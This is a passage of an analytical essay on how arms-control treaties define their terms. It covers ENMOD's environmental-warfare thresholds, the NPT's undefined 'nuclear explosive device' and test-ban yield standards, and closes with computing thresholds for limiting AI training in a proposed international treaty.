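On the other hand, two weeks of rain in one valley is hardly a change in the weather pattern, and American officials had wanted the threshold partly to keep this sort of rainmaking legal. A Dutch delegate looked for hostile uses that the convention would still permit and found only small ones, such as making or clearing fog and diverting a creek near a border. The exemption was probably narrower by 1976 than the one the Joint Chiefs had accepted in 1974.

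The Vietnam campaign covered large parts of Laos and Vietnam over several rainy seasons. It would probably have exceeded the convention's later limits on area and duration if it worked, but would not have been a breach if it had no effect.

### What an effects test leaves free

ENMOD names no technology, so it would cover a new way of steering hurricanes without amendment. But it bans only use, so a country may research, build and test the means of environmental warfare, provided the tests do not harm another party. American officials thought a research ban would be impossible to verify, because civilian and military work on the weather look alike. They also resisted a ban on threats. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 1662 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1976) reports that the American delegate, Joseph Martin, thought the difficulties of applying such a ban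 would outweigh its benefits.

Martin defended the threshold as a way to avoid "essentially trivial issues". His argument has some merit, since a ban with no minimum might cover a smokescreen or a dammed stream. Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor, had made a similar complaint about Pell's draft in the 1974 Senate hearings. He saw little reason to ban clearing fog from a battlefield while high explosives and flame remained legal.

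A drawback of this wording is that other countries may be unable to prove a breach until the harm has happened. The convention bans no particular device, so inspectors have none to look for. A rule that restricted AI systems only after they had caused a stated amount of harm would have the same drawback. Even after the harm, the victim must show that the disaster was not natural. An unusual drought looks much the same whether or not someone caused it, and a government might need years of weather data to make a convincing case. The phrase "could reasonably be expected to result" in the understandings may let a country complain before all the damage has appeared, but that country would still have to show that someone had caused the phenomenon.

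### Herbicides

The 1974 interagency paper treated herbicides separately from environmental warfare. But when Britain asked in April 1976 whether the draft would cover herbicides, Martin answered that it would if their effects were widespread, long-lasting or severe. He added that upsetting a region's ecological balance would be at least a widespread effect.

The parties adopted this answer at their second review conference in September 1992, agreeing by consensus that hostile use of herbicides is illegal if it upsets a region's ecological balance and so causes effects of the required size. The United Nations' record of the closing meeting, *Compte rendu analytique provisoire de la 6ème séance* (1992), shows that Sweden considered the agreement an important complement to the draft Chemical Weapons Convention, which did not settle the argument over herbicides left open by the Geneva Protocol.

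American spraying in Vietnam covered about 20,000 square kilometres and would easily have met this test, but clearing the vegetation around a single base probably would not. The agreement is good but imperfect evidence of what ENMOD means, because only 32 of the 55 parties attended the conference. The absent parties had notice of it, and none seems to have protested.

### The Kuwaiti oil fires

Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells as they left Kuwait in early 1991, and firefighters put out the last fire in November. The smoke spread far beyond several hundred square kilometres, the fires lasted for months, and the economic damage was severe. Any one of these effects would have been enough to meet ENMOD's threshold. Kuwait had joined the convention, but Iraq had signed without ratifying it and so was not bound by the ban.

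The case would have been disputed even if Iraq had been a party. Argentina called the fires a clear example of what the convention prohibited. Peace Magazine's *How Much is Too Much?*, an account of a Canadian symposium on the convention, also suggested that the treaty could forbid bombing Gulf oil wells. The usual objection is that Iraq blew up industrial equipment rather than manipulating a natural process.

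Whether ENMOD applies depends largely on what Iraq was trying to do. If it wanted to deny Kuwait the oil, the smoke was a side effect, and ENMOD does not cover side effects. If it wanted to darken the sky so that enemy pilots could not see their targets, it meant to change the atmosphere and use the change against its enemy, which is much closer to Article II. It may well have wanted both. The UN Security Council avoided the question by holding Iraq liable for environmental damage that resulted from its unlawful invasion, whatever the method.

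### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, most likely by having aircraft release fine particles in the upper atmosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did this naturally and lowered global temperatures by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. ENMOD does not mention the technique, but a large programme would be a deliberate manipulation of natural processes. Its effects would be widespread, and changes in climate patterns are on the committee's list.

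Whether ENMOD banned the programme would therefore depend almost entirely on its purpose. A government would violate the convention if it deliberately ruined a rival's harvests, but not if it caused the same harm by accidentally weakening a neighbour's monsoon while trying to cool its own cities. The understanding on Article III leaves the legality of peaceful uses to other international law.

Taubenfeld saw this gap in 1974. He thought countries might come into conflict over peaceful attempts to improve their weather, and that a ban on weather weapons was therefore too narrow. He wanted to require the consent of any country that a project might harm. He cited as a starting point a scientific group's proposal to prevent modifications that were persistent or covered more than a million square kilometres, at least until scientists agreed about the consequences. ENMOD's area threshold is thousands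 of times smaller, but the convention restricts only hostile acts.

Proving that a programme was hostile would also be difficult. The particles would be easy to detect, but the victim would have to distinguish their effect on its rainfall from ordinary variation, and then show that the other government had intended the damage.

### Must nature be the weapon?

On the usual reading, ENMOD applies only when a state uses nature as its weapon. The scholar Adam Roberts distinguished damage *to* the environment from damage *by* the forces of the environment, and thought the convention covered only the second. Many writers have also assumed that the technique must be highly advanced. Since nobody can create a hurricane, they concluded that the convention bans almost nothing a state might do.

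Much in the drafting history supports the usual reading. The preamble refers to "new means of warfare", and most of the phenomena on the committee's list sound like science fiction. In March 1976 Martin told the committee that the draft concerned the deliberate manipulation of natural forces as a weapon.

In 2024 the legal scholar Joanna Jarose argued for a much broader reading. On this view, a technique can be any method of deliberately changing the environment, including fire, poison and explosives. It violates the convention if a party uses it for a hostile purpose, the effects are large enough and another party suffers damage. Jarose relied on several pieces of evidence:

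- Article II covers "any technique", and plant growth and flowing water are natural processes.
- A Canadian working paper of 1975, which other delegations often cited, included burning vegetation, diverting rivers and causing landslides.
- When delegates complained that the list of phenomena was fanciful, Martin explained that these were examples that would always be violations. They did not mark the outer limit of the ban.
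- Herbicides are a simple technology, and the parties agreed in 1992 that the convention covers them.

Jarose also traced one common dismissal of ENMOD through articles from 2004, 1993 and 1989 to a single 1982 commentary, so some of the apparent agreement among scholars was repetition.

Jarose is right that the technique need not be advanced. At the 1992 conference, Peggy Mason of Canada pointed out that some countries described ENMOD as a treaty about technologies not yet invented, even though they accepted that it covered herbicides. It is hard to see why spraying plants from an aircraft should be the only simple method included. But the conference did not agree on a general rule, and Mason said the parties disagreed fundamentally about the convention's aims.

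The broad reading is less convincing when it covers almost any deliberate change to the environment. The Soviet draft of 1974 expressly covered burning vegetation and altering rivers, but later drafts dropped those examples. Delegates asked for more realistic examples but did not get them. Article I also requires the effects to be the *means* of harming another party. Jarose suggested that China's artificial islands in the South China Sea might violate the convention, because building them destroyed coral reefs and may have harmed Vietnam's fisheries. But China was building bases, and any loss of fish was not its means of harming Vietnam.

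The text best fits a reading between the two, in which the method can be crude but the state must intend to change the environment and to harm its enemy through that change. Destroying a forest to expose enemy troops qualifies, as the herbicide agreement implies, and so does breaching a dam to flood a region. Ukraine's Kakhovka Dam collapsed in June 2023 while Russian forces controlled it, and the water flooded hundreds of square kilometres. Both countries are parties to ENMOD, and each blames the other for the collapse. Russia probably violated ENMOD if it destroyed the dam to cause the flood, but not if the flood was an accident.

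### A complaint procedure without complaints

A party that suspects a breach can first consult the other country. Under Article V it can also ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a committee of experts, which can establish facts and give technical opinions. If it wants a ruling on whether the other country broke the treaty, it has to complain to the Security Council and risk a veto, as under the Biological Weapons Convention.

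No party had used the complaint procedure by the 1992 conference, which noted this with satisfaction, and no formal complaint is known to have been made since. Canada, Finland, Sweden and others wanted to convene the experts to resolve the disagreement over what ENMOD covers. Mason said Canada would consider requesting a meeting before the end of 1994, but there is no record that one took place. In 2013 the UN asked the parties whether they wanted a third review conference. Ten favourable replies would have been enough to call one, but fewer arrived, according to the ICRC.

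The lack of complaints is weak evidence that ENMOD has restrained anyone. The United States stopped its rainmaking in 1972, four years before the convention existed, and most of the techniques on the committee's list are still impossible. The lack of complaints also doesn't show that the ban is worthless, because a ban on something nobody can yet do should produce none. There was also a specific obstacle to complaining on each of the two most obvious occasions. Iraq was not a party in 1991, and Russia could have vetoed any investigation of the Kakhovka flood.

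## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a "nuclear explosive device" left undefined

ENMOD's negotiators recorded what they meant by "widespread", "long-lasting" and "severe", but eight years earlier the negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not define a nuclear weapon. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, and nearly every country has joined it. In Article I, quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (2026), five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" to anyone. In Article II, all the other parties promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them.

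The treaty is much more precise about which states belong in each group. A nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A country that tested its first device later could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, unless the parties amended the treaty.

### Two terms and no definition

The Egyptian negotiator Mohamed Shaker writes in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980) that the American amendments of March 1966 contained the words "nuclear weapons" followed by a blank for a definition. The American delegation said that the treaty needed a definition and that technical experts could write it later, but they never filled in the blank.

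Mason Willrich, a former lawyer at the US arms control agency, suggested a diplomatic reason for leaving the term undefined. The United States kept nuclear warheads in allied countries, where allied aircraft and missiles would carry them in a war. The Soviet Union had agreed to tolerate this. A standard definition would have drawn attention to the Soviet concession by covering the warhead but not the aircraft.

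The two governments settled the meaning outside the text. The United States told its allies, in written answers to their questions, that the treaty covered bombs and warheads but not their delivery vehicles. Secretary of State Dean Rusk repeated this to the Senate in 1968. An American official later testified that the Soviet Union had seen the answers before publication and had not objected. Silence is weaker evidence of agreement than the signed notes on the INF Treaty, but the Soviet Union had good reason to object if it disagreed. Officials also agreed that nuclear demolition mines and warheads for missile defence were nuclear weapons. A nuclear-powered submarine did not count as one because its reactor only propelled it.

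The words "or other nuclear explosive devices" first appeared in the draft treaty in August 1967. At the time, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours or to release natural gas. The American delegation had told the negotiating conference a year earlier that no country could learn to do this without learning to set off a bomb. The phrase seems to come from the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which banned any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion". An American draft of that treaty would have allowed peaceful explosions under controls, but the Soviet Union rejected the controls, so the negotiators banned peaceful explosions as well.

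The technical argument was sound, because a nuclear charge small enough to lower cheaply into the ground is also small enough for an aircraft to carry. According to Shaker, a 25-kiloton nuclear charge would fit in a borehole less than a metre wide, while the same yield in TNT would need a chamber 30 metres across. The Nagasaki bomb, which had a slightly smaller yield, was about one and a half metres wide.

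Shaker points out that "nuclear explosive devices" would have been enough, since every nuclear weapon is one. But the longer phrase, "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", ended any argument about whether a nuclear charge for digging canals was a weapon. The NPT banned this dual-use device for most countries whatever its purpose, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention later applied a general purpose criterion to dual-use germs.

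### Brazil, India and the promise in Article V

Brazil and India led the opposition. India's delegate said that Switzerland did not manufacture cars but would hardly sign away the right to do so. He said India might well prefer to import peaceful nuclear devices, but that should be its own decision.

Brazil argued that a country could build nuclear weapons without ever exploding one, so a ban on explosions would not reliably stop proliferation. That is correct, but it supports tighter limits on making devices rather than an exemption for some of them. Brazil also argued that a country with peaceful explosives would still have to take further steps to make weapons, but it underestimated how much of the work a peaceful programme would already have done. Its third argument was that nobody asked peaceful countries to give up ordinary industrial explosives, but a country could not destroy a city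 by misusing a truckload of dynamite.

Other governments accepted the ban conditionally. Japan told the UN General Assembly that the restriction should lapse if scientists found a way to distinguish peaceful devices from weapons, and Italy stated the same view in a formal note when it signed in January 1969. Shaker doubted that anyone could invent a nuclear explosive that would not work as a weapon.

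As compensation, Article V promised non-nuclear parties the "potential benefits" of peaceful explosions, without discrimination and at a price that excluded research and development. The nuclear powers would keep control of the devices and set them off as a service. The August 1967 drafts had mentioned these benefits only in the preamble. Mexico wrote an operative article, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted most of it in January 1968. The treaty's preamble, in UNODA's *Text of the Treaty*, also promises to share technological by-products of the nuclear powers' work on explosive devices.

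The service looked attractive on paper. In 1964 the US Atomic Energy Commission published projected charges of $350,000 for a 10-kiloton explosion and $600,000 for one of 2 megatons:

$350,000 ÷ 10 kilotons = $35,000 per kiloton

$600,000 ÷ 2,000 kilotons = $300 per kiloton

These prices excluded safety studies, site preparation and the cost of burying the device. They also favoured huge explosions, which were the hardest to carry out near people.

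### Tlatelolco: characteristics suited to war

The *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (the Treaty of Tlatelolco), which Latin American governments had finished in February 1967, did define a nuclear weapon. Article 5 covers any device "capable of releasing nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner" that has "characteristics that are appropriate for use for warlike purposes". The definition excludes a delivery vehicle if it is separable from the device.

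The wording mentions purposes, but it depends on what the device is suited to rather than on the owner's purpose. The US Atomic Energy Act, which seems to have been the model, relied instead on a device's principal purpose, and a Latin American draft of 1966 had also referred to military intent.

Article 18, however, lets the parties carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, including ones with devices "similar to those used in nuclear weapons", provided they respect the rest of the treaty, particularly Articles 1 and 5. Brazil and Argentina took this as permission to build and explode such devices themselves, and Brazil said so in a note when it signed. Wrobel writes in *Brazil, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Latin America as a Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* that Brazil considered the right to peaceful explosions a "question of principle" and wanted to keep the "nuclear path" open.

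Alfonso García Robles, the Mexican diplomat who did most to create the treaty, read the two articles together to mean that a country would have to prove, before setting off a peaceful explosion, that the device did not meet Article 5's definition of a weapon. Experts agreed that this was impossible, so for the time being no party could make or acquire such a device.

García Robles had the better argument. Suppose that Brazil had built a compact 10-kiloton charge to dig a canal. It would release nuclear energy uncontrollably and an air force could drop it, so it would meet both parts of Article 5 and the treaty would ban it. Brazil could fairly object that the phrase about "similar" devices would then permit almost nothing. But Article 18 also provides for collaboration with outside countries, so the phrase could still cover a nuclear power using its own device on a Latin American party's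 behalf. His reading also respects the condition about Article 5, which the Brazilian reading comes close to ignoring.

The disagreement worried the Soviet Union enough that it delayed signing the treaty's protocol for nuclear powers until 1978. When it ratified the protocol in January 1979, it declared that the ban covered any nuclear explosive device.

Nobody tested the Brazilian and Argentine reading in practice. The table of members in *Treaty of Tlatelolco* shows that the treaty took effect for both countries only in 1994, and by then they had given up the argument. In a 1991 bilateral agreement, they renounced all nuclear explosive devices on the ground that nobody could yet tell peaceful ones from military ones. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

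### India's explosion of 1974

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a plutonium device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. It announced a yield of about 12 kilotons, though many outside estimates were lower. India had never joined the NPT, so it did not break that treaty or exploit a gap in it. It had joined the 1963 test ban, but that treaty allows underground explosions if their debris stays within the country.

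The gap was in India's supply agreements, which did not mention explosions. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had provided under an agreement of April 1956. India had promised to use the reactor and its products only for "peaceful purposes". The United States had sold India heavy water for the reactor under a contract with a similar promise. International inspectors did not inspect the reactor.

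Both suppliers had anticipated the problem. In November 1970 the United States told India in writing that it would not regard a nuclear explosion as a peaceful use of plutonium from CIRUS. Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau gave a similar warning in 1971. Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declined to interpret the agreements for a hypothetical case. The following year her defence minister told parliament that Indian scientists were studying underground explosions.

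India's reading of "peaceful purposes" was defensible. The United States had its own programme of peaceful explosions and had just helped write a treaty that promised their benefits to others. A warning from one side also doesn't change an agreement unless the other side accepts it, as the United States had learned with its definition of a "heavy" missile. But India's reading justified the test only if this particular explosion was peaceful. India never used the technology to dig or extract anything, and in 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said the device had been a bomb.

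### Closing the gap

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it in 1976. Suppliers stopped relying on promises of "peaceful purposes" alone. Some of them, later called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting in London in 1975, and the group's 16 members published common guidelines in 1978. A buyer's government had to give assurances "explicitly excluding uses which would result in any nuclear explosive device". The guidelines applied this condition to listed reactors, materials and equipment, so customs officials had specific items to check, although the promise itself remained general. The group included France, which did not join the NPT until 1992.

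The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem. The treaty they signed in July 1974 limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons but did not cover peaceful explosions, so either country could have tested a larger weapon and claimed the explosion was for excavation.

They closed this loophole with the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of May 1976. Any explosion at a declared weapon test site counted as a weapon test, and the new treaty covered explosions anywhere else, with no attempt to distinguish peaceful devices from weapons. Both kinds of explosion had the same 150-kiloton limit, so neither side could gain by relabelling an explosion. For projects such as canals, engineers could fire several charges almost together, up to a total of 1,500 kilotons, only if the other side could confirm that no single charge exceeded 150. For groups totalling more than 150 kilotons,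 the other side could send observers with their own instruments. Tests to develop peaceful devices had to take place at the weapon test sites. The treaty did not come into force until December 1990, by which time both countries had stopped peaceful explosions.

### Is laser fusion a nuclear explosion?

In laser fusion, lasers heat and crush a pellet of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse. The pellet blows apart in less than a billionth of a second, which a physicist could reasonably call a very small thermonuclear explosion. If the apparatus were a "nuclear explosive device", the NPT would prohibit Germany and Japan from building it.

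At the treaty's first review conference in 1975, the United States stated that such an energy source was not a nuclear explosive device if its fuel came in millimetre-sized pellets and a vessel contained the energy without being destroyed. Other parties accepted this in practice, and non-nuclear states have since carried out laser fusion research. The statement was a sensible reading of the term, but it came from one government and described a technology at an early stage.

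The energy released has since grown. In April 2025 the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, obtained 8.6 megajoules from one pellet. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.184 megajoules:

8.6 MJ ÷ 4.184 MJ per kg ≈ 2.1 kg of TNT

This yield is more than the four pounds (1.8 kilograms) that American negotiators once wanted a test ban to exempt for experiments with weapon materials. A definition based only on yield would therefore either ban the laser or permit some small bomb experiments. The Tlatelolco definition works better because it requires characteristics suited to war, which a laser as large as three football fields plainly lacks.

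Fusion machines can still help weapon designers. *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a nuclear-news repost of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that a startup is building a fusion plant in Albuquerque to expose weapon parts to some of the stresses of a nuclear blast. Its developers expect to finish by the end of the decade. The NPT does not forbid this work to the United States, which the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. A non-nuclear-weapon state running the same programme would find it hard to justify having the weapon parts.

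### How small can an explosion be?

Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 does not define its central term. Its first article forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). American negotiators thought a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause trouble.

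The nuclear powers at first wanted to exempt small tests, but they could not agree on a size. In August 1995 President Clinton supported a ban with no permitted yield, and the others eventually followed. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten 2026) describes the negotiators' shared understanding, as recorded in US fact sheets, that the treaty bans any explosion that produces "a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction". In such a reaction, each splitting atom causes on average more than one other to split, so the reaction grows. Scientists may still blow up plutonium with chemical explosives if the chain reaction dies out.

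People call this the "zero-yield" standard, which is slightly misleading because a few atoms also split in a permitted experiment and release a little energy. A test is banned if the chain reaction grows, even if it releases less energy than a firecracker.

The standard also separates laser fusion from bomb experiments, because a fusion pellet has no fission chain reaction. But a pure fusion bomb, which needs no fission charge to set it off, would have no fission chain reaction either, and its detonation would surely be a "nuclear explosion" in the ordinary sense. Researchers were studying this idea when the NPT was new, though nobody is known to have built such a bomb. On this point, the treaty's undefined term is more durable than the technical understanding that governments use to explain it.

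Very small tests have limited but real military value. The table gives the findings of a 2012 US National Academies report, as summarised by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

| Size of nuclear explosion | What a country might gain |
|---|---|
| Barely supercritical | Safety tests, some checks on computer models and validation of some simple fission designs |
| Below 100 tons of TNT | Safety tests and development of simple low-yield weapons |
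| 100 to 1,000 tons | Improved implosion designs and proof tests of compact weapons |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty organisation's monitoring network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more anywhere, and much smaller ones near some former test sites. A country can muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity, a technique called decoupling. In hard rock this might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-ton test would look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons. The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

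### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Russia had just tested two new delivery systems, and it was unclear whether Trump meant tests of missiles, laboratory experiments or nuclear explosions. Within days, his energy secretary said the tests would be "non-critical". President Putin told his officials to prepare options for resuming tests.

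In February 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno gave a different explanation. In a speech included in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he said that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese nuclear tests. He accused Russia of supercritical tests, and said that China had carried out a decoupled explosion on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields of hundreds of tons. The US position had hardened since 2020, when the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that the United States had raised concerns about China's adherence to zero yield without concluding that it had tested.

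China called the charge an outright lie. The monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, but the head of the test ban organisation said the data could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake. Eleven days after the speech, PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) reported that no other government had confirmed the accusation. The United States may have secret intelligence, as it did about Russia's 9M729 missile, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

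A better definition would not have resolved the allegation against China, because everyone agrees that a test of hundreds of tons is a nuclear explosion and China denies that one took place. The wording matters more for Russia, since the alleged tests are so small that they count as explosions only under the zero-yield standard. Although this dispute is also mainly about facts, Rusten recommends talks between governments and weapons laboratories on how each country interprets its own commitment, which suggests that the shared understanding could be firmer.

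The United States has since made its own commitment conditional. RFE/RL reported that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said in February 2026 that the country would not keep to strict zero yield if others did not. AFP's *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* (2026) took this to mean that it was prepared to end its 1992 moratorium. The United States does not appear to have carried out a low-yield nuclear test. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, set off a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of decoupled tests.

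Direct measurement could help more than a new definition. Neutron detectors beside an experiment can show whether it started a self-sustaining chain reaction, and Rusten proposes that the nuclear powers use them voluntarily at their test sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October the Trump administration was pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites. If the visits included the test sites in Nevada and at Lop Nur in China, inspectors could check much of what seismometers miss.

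### Why the term has mostly held

No party to the NPT is known to have built a nuclear bomb and argued that it was not a "nuclear explosive device". Iraq and Libya hid their weapons programmes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a device in 2006. The missing definition was of no use to these governments when they broke or left the treaty, because a device that explodes with the force of thousands of tons of TNT is easy to recognise.

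The treaty also leaves "manufacture" undefined, and that word has been harder to apply. A country can do a lot of work before it has a device, including computer modelling and tests of detonators. William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that building a prototype would violate the treaty, as would making parts useful only in a nuclear explosive. He said that enriching uranium under inspection for a peaceful programme would not violate it. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that Iran had once done work "relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device", but that this had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills. Governments could accept that finding and still disagree about whether Iran had begun to manufacture a device.

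Inspectors usually do not have to answer such questions, because they track nuclear material. Article III of the NPT requires parties without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections meant to reveal any diversion of material to weapons. The agency plans its inspections around fixed amounts, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a first bomb might need. Inspectors can report a shortfall before anyone has to decide what the missing plutonium has become. This depends on the country declaring its material, and Iraq's secret programme before 1991 showed how much inspectors could miss when a country did not.

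The agreed meaning of "nuclear weapon" also creates an exception to safeguards. A submarine reactor is not an explosive device, so a non-nuclear country may withdraw material from normal safeguards to fuel one. Australia and Brazil both plan nuclear-powered submarines, and the IAEA has had to negotiate special arrangements with them.

The lack of a definition might have mattered much more if peaceful explosions had worked. The American programme, Plowshare, carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. One, Sedan, left a crater almost 400 metres wide in Nevada and spread fallout across several states. Others released natural gas, but it was slightly radioactive and no company sold it. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 peaceful explosions and stopped in 1988. No non-nuclear country ever received such an explosion under Article V. South Africa began research on peaceful explosives in the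 early 1970s and went on to build six bombs, which it dismantled before joining the NPT in 1991.

China was the last nuclear power to defend peaceful nuclear explosions. It wanted an exemption for them during the test ban negotiations, but accepted a compromise in June 1996. Under it, once the test ban treaty is in force, any party may ask a review conference to consider allowing such explosions. The conference can recommend an amendment only by consensus, and a single objection at the later amendment conference would also defeat it.

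## Computing thresholds: limiting AI by the size of a training run

Inspectors under the NPT mostly count plutonium and uranium, so they seldom have to decide when a research project has become a bomb. Several proposals for limiting artificial intelligence rely on counting computation for much the same reason. A company trains an AI model by having chips repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts its training data well. A computing threshold limits how much arithmetic this training may use. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation by a computer.

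Engineers usually estimate the total for a language model by multiplying its parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token, and about four more when the chips work out how to correct it. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters on each of 14.8 trillion tokens:

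6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Someone who knew only about the hardware could reach a similar figure. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours, on chips that could do at most 990 trillion operations a second. Large training runs commonly reach a third to a half of the maximum speed. At a third:

2.8 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 330 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Computation is attractive to drafters because a developer can work out the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. A number also leaves less to argue about than a word like "dangerous". Large runs need thousands of specialised chips, and the data centres that house them are harder to hide from inspectors than an algorithm. NVIDIA designs most of these chips, one Taiwanese company makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company builds a machine essential to making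 them.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The most detailed treaty text built on this measure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. It believes that superintelligent AI, built with anything like present methods, would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building such a system. They would have preferred to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they settled on computation as an "available proxy".

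| Limit in the draft | Size | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | Over 10²² FLOP | The developer must report the run, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | Over 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may do this much further training on an existing model |
| Strict Threshold | Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may carry out the run |
| Covered chip cluster | Over 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep the chips in a declared facility under monitoring |

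Sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The chip limit and the FLOP limits support each other. On optimistic assumptions, a hobbyist with 16 undeclared H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, but two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴.

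The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3 and many other models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 30 with more than 10²⁵. The drafters set the threshold below the state of the art to allow for better algorithms. They cite the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap existing ships.

The lower limit on post-training deals mainly with those existing models. Developers have published the parameters of many of them, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could stop anyone from improving them with a great deal of further training. The technical body that runs the agreement could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

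The drafters also anticipated some ways developers might try to evade the limits. Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, so officials would count either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever was higher. Switching to 8-bit numbers would therefore not lower a developer's count. Any unauthorised run above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so other governments would not have to prove the developer's purpose, which has been difficult under the Biological Weapons Convention.

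However, the text doesn't specify whether officials should add together successive runs on the same model, a question ENMOD also leaves open for a series of small cloud-seeding operations. A developer could train a model to just under the ban's threshold and then continue training it in many small rounds. Inspectors could refuse any round above 10²² FLOP, but smaller ones would need no approval. A sentence requiring a running total would close this gap in the text, but inspectors would still have to find the small rounds.

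### How fast a fixed number loses its meaning

A FLOP threshold limits the computation used to train an AI model. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold permits more capable models every year. Limits on warship tonnage have a similar weakness, because designers can find ways to build a more capable ship of the same tonnage. The ABM Treaty's limit on radars held up better because physics ties a radar's reach to its power and antenna size.

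Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many different tests on one scale to compare models over time, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose that a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. After two years it would need:

10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

It would fall below 10²⁴ after about 2.6 years, and the MIRI draft would then no longer ban it. That time depends heavily on the rate, which is uncertain. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year. A LessWrong forum post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a far higher one.

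| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after two years | Time until below 10²⁴ (no longer banned) | Time until below 10²² (no longer monitored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The figure of 60 is probably too high as a general rate. A commenter objected that it depended on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. But the commenter accepted that this kind of catching up happens, and a treaty would have to deal with it. If the first developer to reach a dangerous capability does so inefficiently, the second may need far less computation than the average rate suggests.

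Decay may also be slower, because many improvements work well only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one technique makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. A sixfold gain measured on the biggest models might therefore shrink as developers tried to reproduce the same capability with smaller and smaller runs. The table's dates are based on a constant gain, so the later ones are less reliable than the earlier ones.

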